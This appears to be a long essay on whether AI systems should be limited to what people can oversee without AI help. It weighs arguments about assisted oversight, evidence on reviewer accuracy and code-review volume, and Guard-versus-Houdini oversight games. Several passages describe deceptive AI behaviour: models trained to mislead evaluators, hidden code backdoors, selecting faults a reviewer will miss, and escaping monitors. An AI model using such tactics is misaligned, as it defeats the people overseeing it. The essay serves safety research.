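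The unaided limit seems to offer a base case. If people can catch enough of a system's serious faults without help, that system is a natural choice for the first assistant. Leike's first assistant, trained only on tasks that people can reliably evaluate, is meant to be such a system. A supporter of the limit would have trouble claiming both that systems within it are safe to use and that no safe assistant exists.

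The better defence is that judging a stronger system is a new task for the assistant. People may have confirmed that it finds bugs in short programs, but they can't confirm its verdict on a program of a million lines, which is outside the tasks they checked it on. The difficulty then lies mostly in the step from one assistant to the next, where people must again rely on good behaviour carrying over from work they can check to work they can't.

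#### The ignorant client

Even a harmless assistant may be little use to people who don't understand the problem they have given it. John Wentworth (2023) made this case against having AI systems do alignment research in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince her that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who outsource alignment research to AI would be in the client's position.

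In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. The model writes the sort of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague examines its inner workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. None of them realises that the answer has nothing to do with what the action would cause. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler but also to go unnoticed, and people can't improve by trial and error if they don't know they have failed.

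Proving an assistant safe would answer Krueger's objection but not Wentworth's, because the weak point Wentworth identifies is what the human knows. He proposes that people become more expert themselves, and he thinks even partial expertise helps. Greater expertise also raises the level of AI capability that people can oversee unaided, so his proposal suits both supporters of the limit and people who hope to go beyond it.

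The commenter Jonathan Paulson replied that the argument "proves way too much", because people outsource mental work all the time and Apple's Tim Cook couldn't have designed an iPhone by himself. Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually works for other reasons, often because the client could have done the work or is buying something fairly standard. Other experts can also catch mistakes that clients miss, as doctors can when placebos fool patients.

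A second commenter, DirectedEvolution, thought the real requirement was being able to recognise success. A president who knew nothing about rockets could still see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. But no reward could have got Louis XV a smallpox vaccine, partly because people in his time had no standard way to tell whether a treatment worked. DirectedEvolution agreed that alignment currently has no such test. The smallpox case does suggest that people can extend their judgement by inventing better methods, since modern clinical trials let them assess a vaccine they could never have designed.

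Leike is more hopeful, and extends his principle about evaluation and generation to academic research, including alignment research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* distinguishes alignment research that experiments and formal methods can test from more conceptual work. The testable research is a good candidate for automation, and its results could then help with the conceptual work. This seems the most promising route past Wentworth's objection, though it leaves the conceptual work, where a wrong idea can sound right, until last.

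#### Trusting a weaker assistant

People trust many instruments they have tested but don't fully understand, and they could treat an AI assistant the same way. A developer might use an older, weaker model with a long record of good behaviour to flag suspicious code before a stronger model runs it. The older model may be too limited to plan a deception, so its overseers would mainly have to watch for mistakes.

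The drawback is that a weaker assistant may not understand what the stronger system is doing. Christiano's scheme in the Conjecture discussion avoids this by making the two equally capable. A planning AI proposes actions, and a supervising AI helps people evaluate a random sample of them. Both AIs are built on the same model and given the same data. If the evaluations are good enough, any action that the planner knows people would dislike on reflection earns a low reward.

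Alfour asked why the supervisor should be any good at judging kinds of dangerous plans that were absent from its training. Christiano replied by asking what would let the planner learn to make such plans while the supervisor, with the same knowledge, failed to recognise them. That is a good answer to a worry about competence, but it doesn't establish trust, since a supervisor built on the same model could share the planner's faults. Christiano named two main ways the scheme could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or the planner might behave well in training and then pursue other goals later. The supervisor is meant to address the first problem.

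A developer therefore has to trade an assistant's capability against how thoroughly people can test it. An assistant weak enough for people to have tested thoroughly may miss important problems, and making it strong enough to keep up with the system it supervises makes it as hard to verify as that system.

#### Faults that a person can confirm

Much of this matters less when the assistant only points out faults, because people can check each one. Suppose that people working alone find 12 of the 20 serious faults in the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, and an assistant then points them to six more, which they confirm. They have caught 18 faults without taking the assistant's word for any of them. If a useless or hostile assistant stayed silent, they would still have the 12 they found alone, provided they searched just as hard. An assistant that raised false alarms could still waste their time.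 *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* gives some early support for the general idea. It found that people working with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or the people did alone.

This is a real exception to the premise, but it covers only rejections. A person can check a fault that the assistant reports, but can't check in the same way that it missed nothing. Someone who approves the other 982 outputs because the assistant found no faults in them is therefore trusting the assistant. Krueger's extra filter stays within the exception because it uses AI assistance only as a further reason to reject a system.

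#### Cost and quantity

The premise seems weakest where the obstacle is money. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central case is an AI whose actions people could understand if they spent long enough on each, rather than the one people usually picture, whose actions no human could ever understand. There are too many actions for people to spend that long on each, so assistance would get better oversight out of each hour of human time.

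The post distinguishes two kinds of shortage. Reviewers may produce too few verdicts for the budget, or produce them too late, so that agents sit idle waiting for permission. It also suggests that more capable models may learn from fewer examples. A developer could then put much more human effort into each verdict used in training, and people might be able to oversee more without AI assistance than current practice suggests.

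If people can judge any single action given enough time, they can also audit the assistant. Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, an assistant reviews all of them, and a thorough human review of one action takes four hours. Twenty people could re-examine 40 randomly chosen verdicts a day, or 320 in eight days. If the assistant was right about all 320, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%. They would have measured its reliability on its actual work using only human judgment.

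This would be good enough for many kinds of training but not for preventing disasters, because an error rate just under 1% still allows nearly 100 wrong verdicts a day. If an agent attempted something dangerous once in every 10,000 actions and the assistant missed it each time, the eight-day audit would have a 97% chance of finding nothing.

The post concedes that some actions may be so subtle that overseeing one would use up a project's whole budget, which makes oversight impossible in practice. Krueger's objection that the base case is missing is serious for such actions. But the unaided limit, as defined earlier, also excludes systems that just produce more ordinary work than people have time to read. The missing base case is a much weaker reason to exclude these systems, because people can audit the AI assistants that would help them oversee the work.

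### 4. So developers should limit the systems

The first three premises concern work that people can't judge. Someone could accept all three and conclude only that nobody should give AI systems such work. The longest exchange under Krueger's post was about whether the limit should apply to tasks or to systems.

A commenter replied that anyone who dislikes AI doing tasks that humans can't evaluate should worry about developers building larger models and training them in ways that bring out intelligent behaviour. On this view, a system's competence matters much more than its job, so the better norm for preventing an AI takeover is to stop creating systems smart enough to carry one out. The commenter suspected that faster scaling of language models was already harmful on balance, and supported efforts to persuade or pressure laboratories to slow down.

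The commenter thought a norm about tasks could fail in two ways. Developers might keep building smarter systems but train them only on tasks where the feedback comes from real-world results, such as profit. The systems would become very good at predicting and manipulating whatever their developers measure. This would risk reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by means its developers didn't intend, and deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Alternatively, developers might build ever larger models and never train them to act. Then a little extra training by anyone, or a small quirk in the model itself, could cause a catastrophe.

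The commenter would not have opposed a consensus against giving language models complicated work, but objected to protecting that consensus by discouraging research on aligning AI systems that do complex tasks. If a dangerously competent system already exists, people will probably want aligned systems that can do complex work to help them survive it.

Krueger called this view reasonable but saw no conflict between the two norms. He expected them to succeed or fail together, because both depend on whether humanity is worried enough about AI and coordinated enough to act. He also wrote that without reinforcement learning or other methods that seem designed to produce agents, developers probably wouldn't get agents for a long time.

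Someone else pointed out that turning a passive model into an agent might take only a short program that asks the model for the best next action towards a goal, carries it out, reports the result and asks again. Krueger said he had meant to include such engineering among the methods to avoid. The next objection was that somebody would do it anyway, even if other developers held back, and the reply in the thread accepted this.

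Suppose again that a model could run a company, but that its owner uses it only to fix bugs. A norm about tasks allows this because a programmer can read each change, but a norm about systems forbids building the model at all.

The norm about systems handles this case better. The owner, or a thief who copies the model, can turn it into an AI CEO by changing its instructions and connecting it to the company's accounts. The model could also be dangerous while fixing bugs. If it had goals of its own, it could use its understanding of the business to leave a small weakness in the code that would become useful months later, while the programmer checked only whether the bug was gone. Krueger's point about training is some reassurance, since a model that was never rewarded for long-term success may be less inclined to scheme, but it is less reassuring now that developers train and sell agents as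 ordinary products.

The opposite case supports a norm about tasks. Suppose a company puts a mediocre model in charge of its payroll and lets it run for a year without review. The model is too weak to raise concerns about an AI takeover, but it could still leave thousands of people unpaid. A limit on system capability doesn't stop anyone from giving a weak system too much responsibility.

Krueger was therefore right that people can want both norms. But even if the two tend to succeed together, campaigners with limited influence still have to decide which to ask for first, and the commenter objected to making the norm about tasks the main request. Following that norm also takes more self-control, because a company that owns a model capable of running the business has to resist using that ability every day, rather than deciding once not to build the model.

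The commenter's version has its own weakness, which is that it treats a model's size as a rough guide to its capability, although elicitation can make a model of fixed size much more capable. The unaided limit accounts for this but is harder to apply, because counting a model's parameters is easier than finding out whether it could run a company.

Another commenter noted that Krueger's alternative also has drawbacks. By Krueger's own account, getting AI systems to do simple things safely would probably require them to learn from fewer examples, and that would make AI more capable in general. Krueger largely agreed, but he still preferred a norm of doing less ambitious things properly to one of attempting the most ambitious things and treating safety as secondary.

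### 5. The limit would be enough

The limit concerns what overseers are able to catch, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks. A coding agent might be well within the limit when a developer tests it with careful reviewers, and then change a customer's database overnight with nobody reading the log. Its faults could go unnoticed even if every one of them would be obvious to anyone who looked.

Overseers who do look will still miss some faults, and they will miss more as the number of actions grows. If a system takes a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is seriously faulty, overseers who catch 90% of the faults still miss ten a day. People who mean to do harm are a separate problem, since a system they can fully oversee may be just what they need, and they will approve of what it does.

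Several AI systems may also exceed the limit together even if each stays within it alone. In the Conjecture discussion, Alfour worried that developers would align individual systems in a narrow sense, and that those systems would then become parts of larger arrangements of models, tools and people that nobody had aligned. Christiano agreed in principle that a model with even a simple workspace, such as pencil and paper, can do kinds of thinking that don't occur inside the model. The combination could end up deliberately disempowering people without any part of the model representing that fact. He also argued that anyone who evaluates an AI's plans should count these effects among the plans' consequences. A developer can do that for the tools it supplies, but it has no practical way to test its system alongside every other company's.

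Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, applies a stricter standard. He argues that where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety", and that AI can at best be made safer, never completely safe. By that standard the unaided limit is insufficient, but so is every alternative except not building such systems. His argument also concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and he accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The limit is meant to keep developers somewhere between these two extremes, and the worst case is little evidence about systems in that range.

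A weaker form of the claim, that the limit makes adequate oversight possible, is easier to defend. Somebody would still have to pay the overseers, give them the authority to stop a system, and make sure they read its log.

### Which premises carry the most weight

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI assistance can't be trusted to extend human judgement, and on the step from limiting tasks to limiting systems. People who work on scalable oversight already agree that someone must be able to judge an AI system's work and that unaided people can't always do it. If they are right that assistance can close the gap, the argument would support a higher limit, set at what people can oversee with AI assistance, which Pachocki's wording would allow. If the step to limiting systems fails, the argument supports only a rule about how people may use AI, which a developer could obey while building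 models of any capability.

The claim about assistance also determines how long the limit should last. Yampolskiy's arguments, if sound, would justify a permanent limit. Krueger wrote only that nobody had yet built an assistant and shown it to be safe, which is a reason to keep the limit until somebody does.

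## How far unaided human judgement reaches

No published study seems to have measured what share of a current frontier model's serious faults people catch without AI assistance. Researchers have studied parts of this problem: how well people answer questions outside their field, how easily a fluent argument persuades them, and how much of a system's work they read when there is a lot of it.

### Difficulty

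In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the questions to test AI reasoning, reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, although they had free use of the web and took more than half an hour on average. People who had a PhD in the field, or were studying for one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting cases that the experts flagged in retrospect.

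Guessing among four options would score 25% on average. If someone knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, a score of 34% corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers, and 65% to about 53%. Searching the web did little to make up for missing expertise.

People are often better at checking an answer than at producing one, but GPQA is closer to checking than it looks, because the right answer is always on the page and the person only has to recognise it. An overseer would also see the model's reasoning, which could expose a mistake or help to hide one. GPT-4 scored 39% when the questions came out in 2023, so non-experts were already in a poor position to correct a chatbot on graduate-level science. Later models have improved substantially.

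Comparing experts with today's models on GPQA is harder, because developers usually test on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. This selection makes experts look more accurate than they are and non-experts less accurate.

Experts also miss a lot, even in material that other experts have vetted. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

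Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that on 12 June Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The share was no higher in the hardest tier, where Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems (38%), compared with 128 of the other 300 (43%). The AI-assisted review had flagged a third of the problems a month earlier, so later checking must have found more. Epoch AI's notices don't separate what people found from what AI found.

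According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, an earlier human review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. At most 23% of the problems were therefore faulty, little more than half the later rate. With only 35 problems, some of the difference could be chance, and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. Still, the mathematicians who first vetted FrontierMath had missed all of the errors, and people could apparently confirm them once something pointed to them. For this kind of work, people seem to be much better at confirming errors than at finding them.

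Expert time is also scarce. In the second round of First Proof, 30 mathematicians vetted AI answers to research problems. The graders met at Harvard for two days of intensive review, Scientific American reported. There were at most 40 answers, so if all 30 mathematicians attended both days, the review averaged at least a day and a half of expert time per answer. Lauren Williams of the First Proof team called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task".

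People can sometimes oversee AI work on extremely hard problems by choosing what form an answer must take. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 unsolved problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, and accepted only answers with a proof in Lean, which a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), with a budget of $300 per problem. A system that solved all 68 would be far ahead of any mathematician, yet people would only have to confirm that the 68 formal statements matched the original problems.

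### Persuasion

The people in the GPQA study faced hard questions, but nobody was trying to talk them into a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's work before and after training that rewarded it for seeming right. The models were small even then, with about seven billion parameters each, so the study is now of interest mainly for its findings about the evaluators.

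In the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences and once with one built for the task.

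| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong work that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' work, but evaluators approved more of it. In the reading task, people judging the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators weren't being lazy, since on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the earlier model's and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

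*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage the questions were about. The model in training saw so little of it that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could only learn to sound right. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They reran only one setup, with the reading task fixed and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model stopped gaming the reward.

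Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and the faults they found affected how the models learned rather than how people judged the results. The evaluators approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned little except how to be plausible, even though they had the whole passage in front of them. Time was a large part of the problem. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for the reading task, so people could answer the questions, but not dependably in three minutes with a persuasive wrong argument beside them.

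More recent models can also be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

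The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points, from 6.0 for uncoached debaters in the same comparison. Debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It still moved people by almost ten points, but much of its persuasive power had come from the amount of information it could give them.

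The effect extended to donations, with AI raising more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

The participants weren't overseers, and an auditor who expects to be misled may be harder to persuade. Policy questions also don't have answers that can be marked right or wrong, so a person who changes their mind about a tax may have learned something. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI could persuade auditors, but they didn't test this risk. The result still suggests a simple precaution that needs no AI assistance: keeping a system's explanations short and giving overseers time to check each claim.

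Accuracy tests overstate how well a persuadable overseer can judge a model's work, because the faults in them usually weren't chosen to fool that overseer. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the faults in such a test. The 10% she misses probably have something in common, and training a model on her approval rewards it for producing more faults of that kind. A capable model might also choose such faults deliberately. If it can produce ten faulty versions of a piece of work, each with an independent 10% chance of getting past her, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A model that can tell which version will pass therefore cuts her catch rate from 90% to about 35%, even though the work itself is no harder.

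In the study by Wen and colleagues, programming evaluators caught about 70% of the wrong programs from the original model and 52% from the trained one. Anyone who had tested the evaluators only on the original model would have badly overestimated how many of the trained model's wrong programs they would catch.

Talking with the system can lower reviewers' accuracy further. A reviewer who doubts a result will often ask the system to explain it, and a persuasive explanation can remove a justified doubt. Tests in which reviewers work alone don't measure this effect. Persuasive explanations can also improve accuracy by correcting false alarms, but reviewers could rely on this only if they already knew that the system argues honestly.

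### Volume

Being able to judge a piece of work well is of limited use to an overseer who has time to review only a fraction of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the main code. The average for an active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

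The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more reviewing. But the number without one rose from 61 to about 245, including those that no person reviewed, which rose from 11 to about 99. Some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading that found no problems. But the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their approvals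 without comment roughly doubled, which looks more like a shortage of time.

The usual signs of worse code didn't appear. The company merged 91% of its pull requests at the start and 85% at the end, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If people had been blocking a lot of obviously broken code and then stopped, reverts and quick fixes should have jumped. He and colleagues reasonably take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

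But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change. A security hole that nobody has exploited yet doesn't raise the revert rate, and neither does working code that no one on the staff understands. The merge rate is even less informative, since a company that reviews less strictly will merge more. A flat revert rate can also hide a growing number of failures. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, and the revert rate looked stable only because pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

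The flat merge and revert rates don't measure unaided oversight either. AI review covered about 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% afterwards, and towards the end the company approved some code changes automatically. The rates would look the same whether the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for or there were fewer serious faults to catch.

One company with unlimited AI budgets may be unusual, but open-source projects show a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether AI researchers understand the work they approve. It compares code from 224 organisations with AI projects in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with their code from late 2025 to June 2026. Among code changes that people reviewed, the number of human comments per thousand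 lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for those without.

Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, because AI tools may write longer code that needs less discussion per line, and experienced reviewers may comment only on what matters. Comments per line also fell in changes without traces of AI, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation unless much of the AI use went undetected. That is possible, because the researchers regard the 17% of changes in which they found traces as a minimum.

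The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying that by the lower comment rates gives between 1.0 and 1.3 times the original number of comments. This estimate is approximate because it combines a median with an average over all projects, but it fits the company that He and colleagues studied, where the typical reviewer kept commenting at the same pace as before. In both places, people seem to have given about the same amount of detailed criticism as before, spread over far more code.

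People reviewed the smallest share of changes from the most automated accounts. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about 50% of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but less than 30% by the end of the study period, or about 40% in projects that were active throughout. Only 3% to 7% of fleet changes had comments on particular lines. For other accounts, people still reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI. They reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes, but the difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

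Other studies of open-source code also have mixed findings. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such difference in rounds, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. AI-written code may be reviewed more closely than human code when somebody reviews it, but also be more likely to get no review at all.

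Some staff at frontier developers describe losing touch with the code more completely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that there was no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first had written. He thought that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes from three people, one anonymous and one pseudonymous, and they don't show how much code goes unread at either company. They still matter because these companies build the systems that the limit would apply to, and the speakers had no obvious reason to make themselves look careless.

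It is also getting harder to measure how well people review code without AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and only 1% had no experience of AI review. Recent figures on "human review" therefore mostly describe people using AI. To get an unaided baseline, researchers would have to take the tools away, and might then be testing people who are out of practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI use impaired developers' ability to read and debug code while they learned a new library.

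### Where expert judgement worked

Experts judge much better when they already know the problem well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help and wrote research papers. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had built and run what they needed but had made little progress on the questions.

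An overseer who checked only whether the code ran could have been impressed. The original authors had spent months on the question and knew what an answer would involve, so they could tell that the agents had not answered it. They were about as well prepared as a human judge can be.

The method is also hard to extend because it needs people who have already done the research, which defeats much of the purpose of giving the work to an AI system. Kirgis and colleagues chose it partly because the alternative was to send AI-written papers to anonymous peer reviewers, a system they describe as overstretched and erratic. The study covers only two papers, and the authors may have favoured their own way of tackling the problem. Rejecting work that makes little progress is also easier than finding a single error in work that mostly succeeds, and overseers will have to do more of the latter as agents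 improve.

### Whether today's systems are past the limit

How far unaided human judgement reaches differs by task, and the evidence is strongest for software. Where agents write most of the code, human reviewers no longer examine all of it, and nobody has measured what share of the serious faults they catch. Paying for more reviewers could solve part of the problem. At the company that He and colleagues studied, keeping the original number of pull requests per reviewer would have taken about twice as many reviewers as it had. But the reviewers are mostly developers, so the company would have lost much of the time that AI had saved. A good programmer with enough time can still judge many individual changes, but an organisation that can't afford to pay for that time can't oversee a frontier coding agent working at full speed without AI assistance.

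In mathematics, humans can judge theorems without AI assistance when they have a short formal statement and a Lean proof. They can't yet do so for OpenAI's October manuscripts without formal proofs, and the FrontierMath corrections are a reason to doubt that one round of expert vetting would be enough to change that.

By the time of GPT-4, specialised science was already beyond what lay overseers could judge. Experts can judge much more, but they too got at least a quarter of the GPQA questions wrong, and no comparable study has measured how well they find faults in a current model's scientific work. Experts could apparently still judge agents' open-ended AI research in July 2026, at least when they knew the question intimately, because the agents' failures were plain to them. In Leike's judgement, hired raters could assess ordinary conversation around 2024, and nothing here overturns that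 for questions whose answers people can look up.

The limit covers everything a system can do, so a system exceeds it if even one set of its tasks is beyond human oversight. By that standard, the frontier models of late 2026 exceed the limit, mainly because they produce more than people have time to check. There is much less evidence that experts with ample time can't judge individual pieces of their work. A developer that wanted to return to the limit might therefore recover a good deal of oversight by slowing a system down or restricting the form of its answers, without making the model less capable. But those restrictions would count only if nobody could simply remove them.

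All of these measurements probably overstate the overseers' ability in one respect, because none of the studies asked people to find a fault that a frontier model had hidden on purpose. The wrong programs that Wen and colleagues showed to students came from a model with no plan to deceive anyone, and the errors in FrontierMath were honest mistakes by mathematicians.

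## Setting the limit by testing the overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) staged contests in which one AI system tried to get past another that was overseeing it. They measured how the overseer's chance of success changed with the capability of each side. If humans were tested as overseers in the same way, without AI assistance, the limit would be the AI capability at which their success rate drops below the required minimum.

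Other researchers would instead ask the people responsible for an AI system to explain it, and halt the work when they can't.

### Guards and Houdinis

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini. They had models play both roles against one another and converted the win rates into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Each model got one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and the difference between two scores gives the odds:

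P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini score − Guard score) / 400))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected scores to stay flat among models too weak to play the game, rise steadily with general ability above that level, and flatten again once a model had mastered the game. They checked this with a simple game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by making the total 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. The models' scores roughly followed the expected pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

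The upper plateau means that some tasks may need no limit. If a system's ability to hide faults levels off well below people's ability to find them, making the system more capable doesn't make it harder to oversee.

Engels and colleagues then ran four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column gives their estimate of the Guard's chance of success against a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points higher.

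| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one secret killer among them | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters defend opposite answers, and a judge who can't see the source text picks one | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a flaw in a program, and the Guard inspects the code | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
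| Wargames | An AI system at a fictional company tries to escape from its monitor | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The other figures are low, but none comes from an actual contest. The models' ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so the researchers had to extend their fitted lines to reach a gap of 400. They ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

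Backdoor Code is the closest to what human reviewers do. The Houdini started with one of 225 competition-level programs and had to add a flaw that made the program give a wrong result on an input of the Houdini's choice while still passing its existing tests. It had up to five attempts to make a working backdoor. The Guard then judged the code five times, and the majority verdict counted. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, though the working ones were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often obvious to humans and that real attacks can spread across several files. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence about how a good programmer would do.

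Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the Guard starts ahead and gains more from extra ability than the Houdini. Only part of that advice helps people who work without AI, because their ability doesn't rise when a new model comes out. They can keep a lead only if the Houdini doesn't get better with extra ability, as in Wargames, and their position would worsen in a game like Backdoor Code. The Wargames result is weak reassurance, though, because the models only described their escapes and another model judged whether they had succeeded.

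### From a gap to a limit

A simplified example shows how a required success rate would turn into a limit. The point values in it are invented. Let d be the system's lead in general ability minus the overseer's advantage from checking being easier than doing. Then:

success = 1 / (1 + 10^(d / 400))

A 90% success rate requires a d of about −382, and 99% requires about −798. If checking is worth 400 points, people who must succeed 90% of the time can oversee a system at most 18 points more capable than they are, but if they must succeed 99% of the time, the system has to be at least 398 points less capable than they are. Raising the required success rate from 90% to 99% therefore lowers the limit by 416 points, more than the whole capability range of the models that Engels and colleagues tested.

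Stricter standards exist for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite a US standard that requires a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be less than one in 10,000 per year. A failure rate of one in 10,000 contests would require a d of about −1,600.

The required success rate also depends on how often the contest is repeated. Engels and colleagues consider the case where oversight has to succeed repeatedly and a single failure means a permanent loss of control. They define the "control half life" as the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. It is about seven rounds with a 90% success rate per round, and 69 rounds with a 99% rate.

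### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues also modelled nested scalable oversight, their term for the kind of chain that Leike's levels and Krueger's "induction" describe. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so they multiply the steps' success rates.

Suppose the final system leads the first overseer by 800 points, and checking is worth 400 points at every step. The same formula gives:

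| Steps | Lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are each less likely to fail, but the chain needs more of them. Four steps work best here, and the chain still fails two-thirds of the time.

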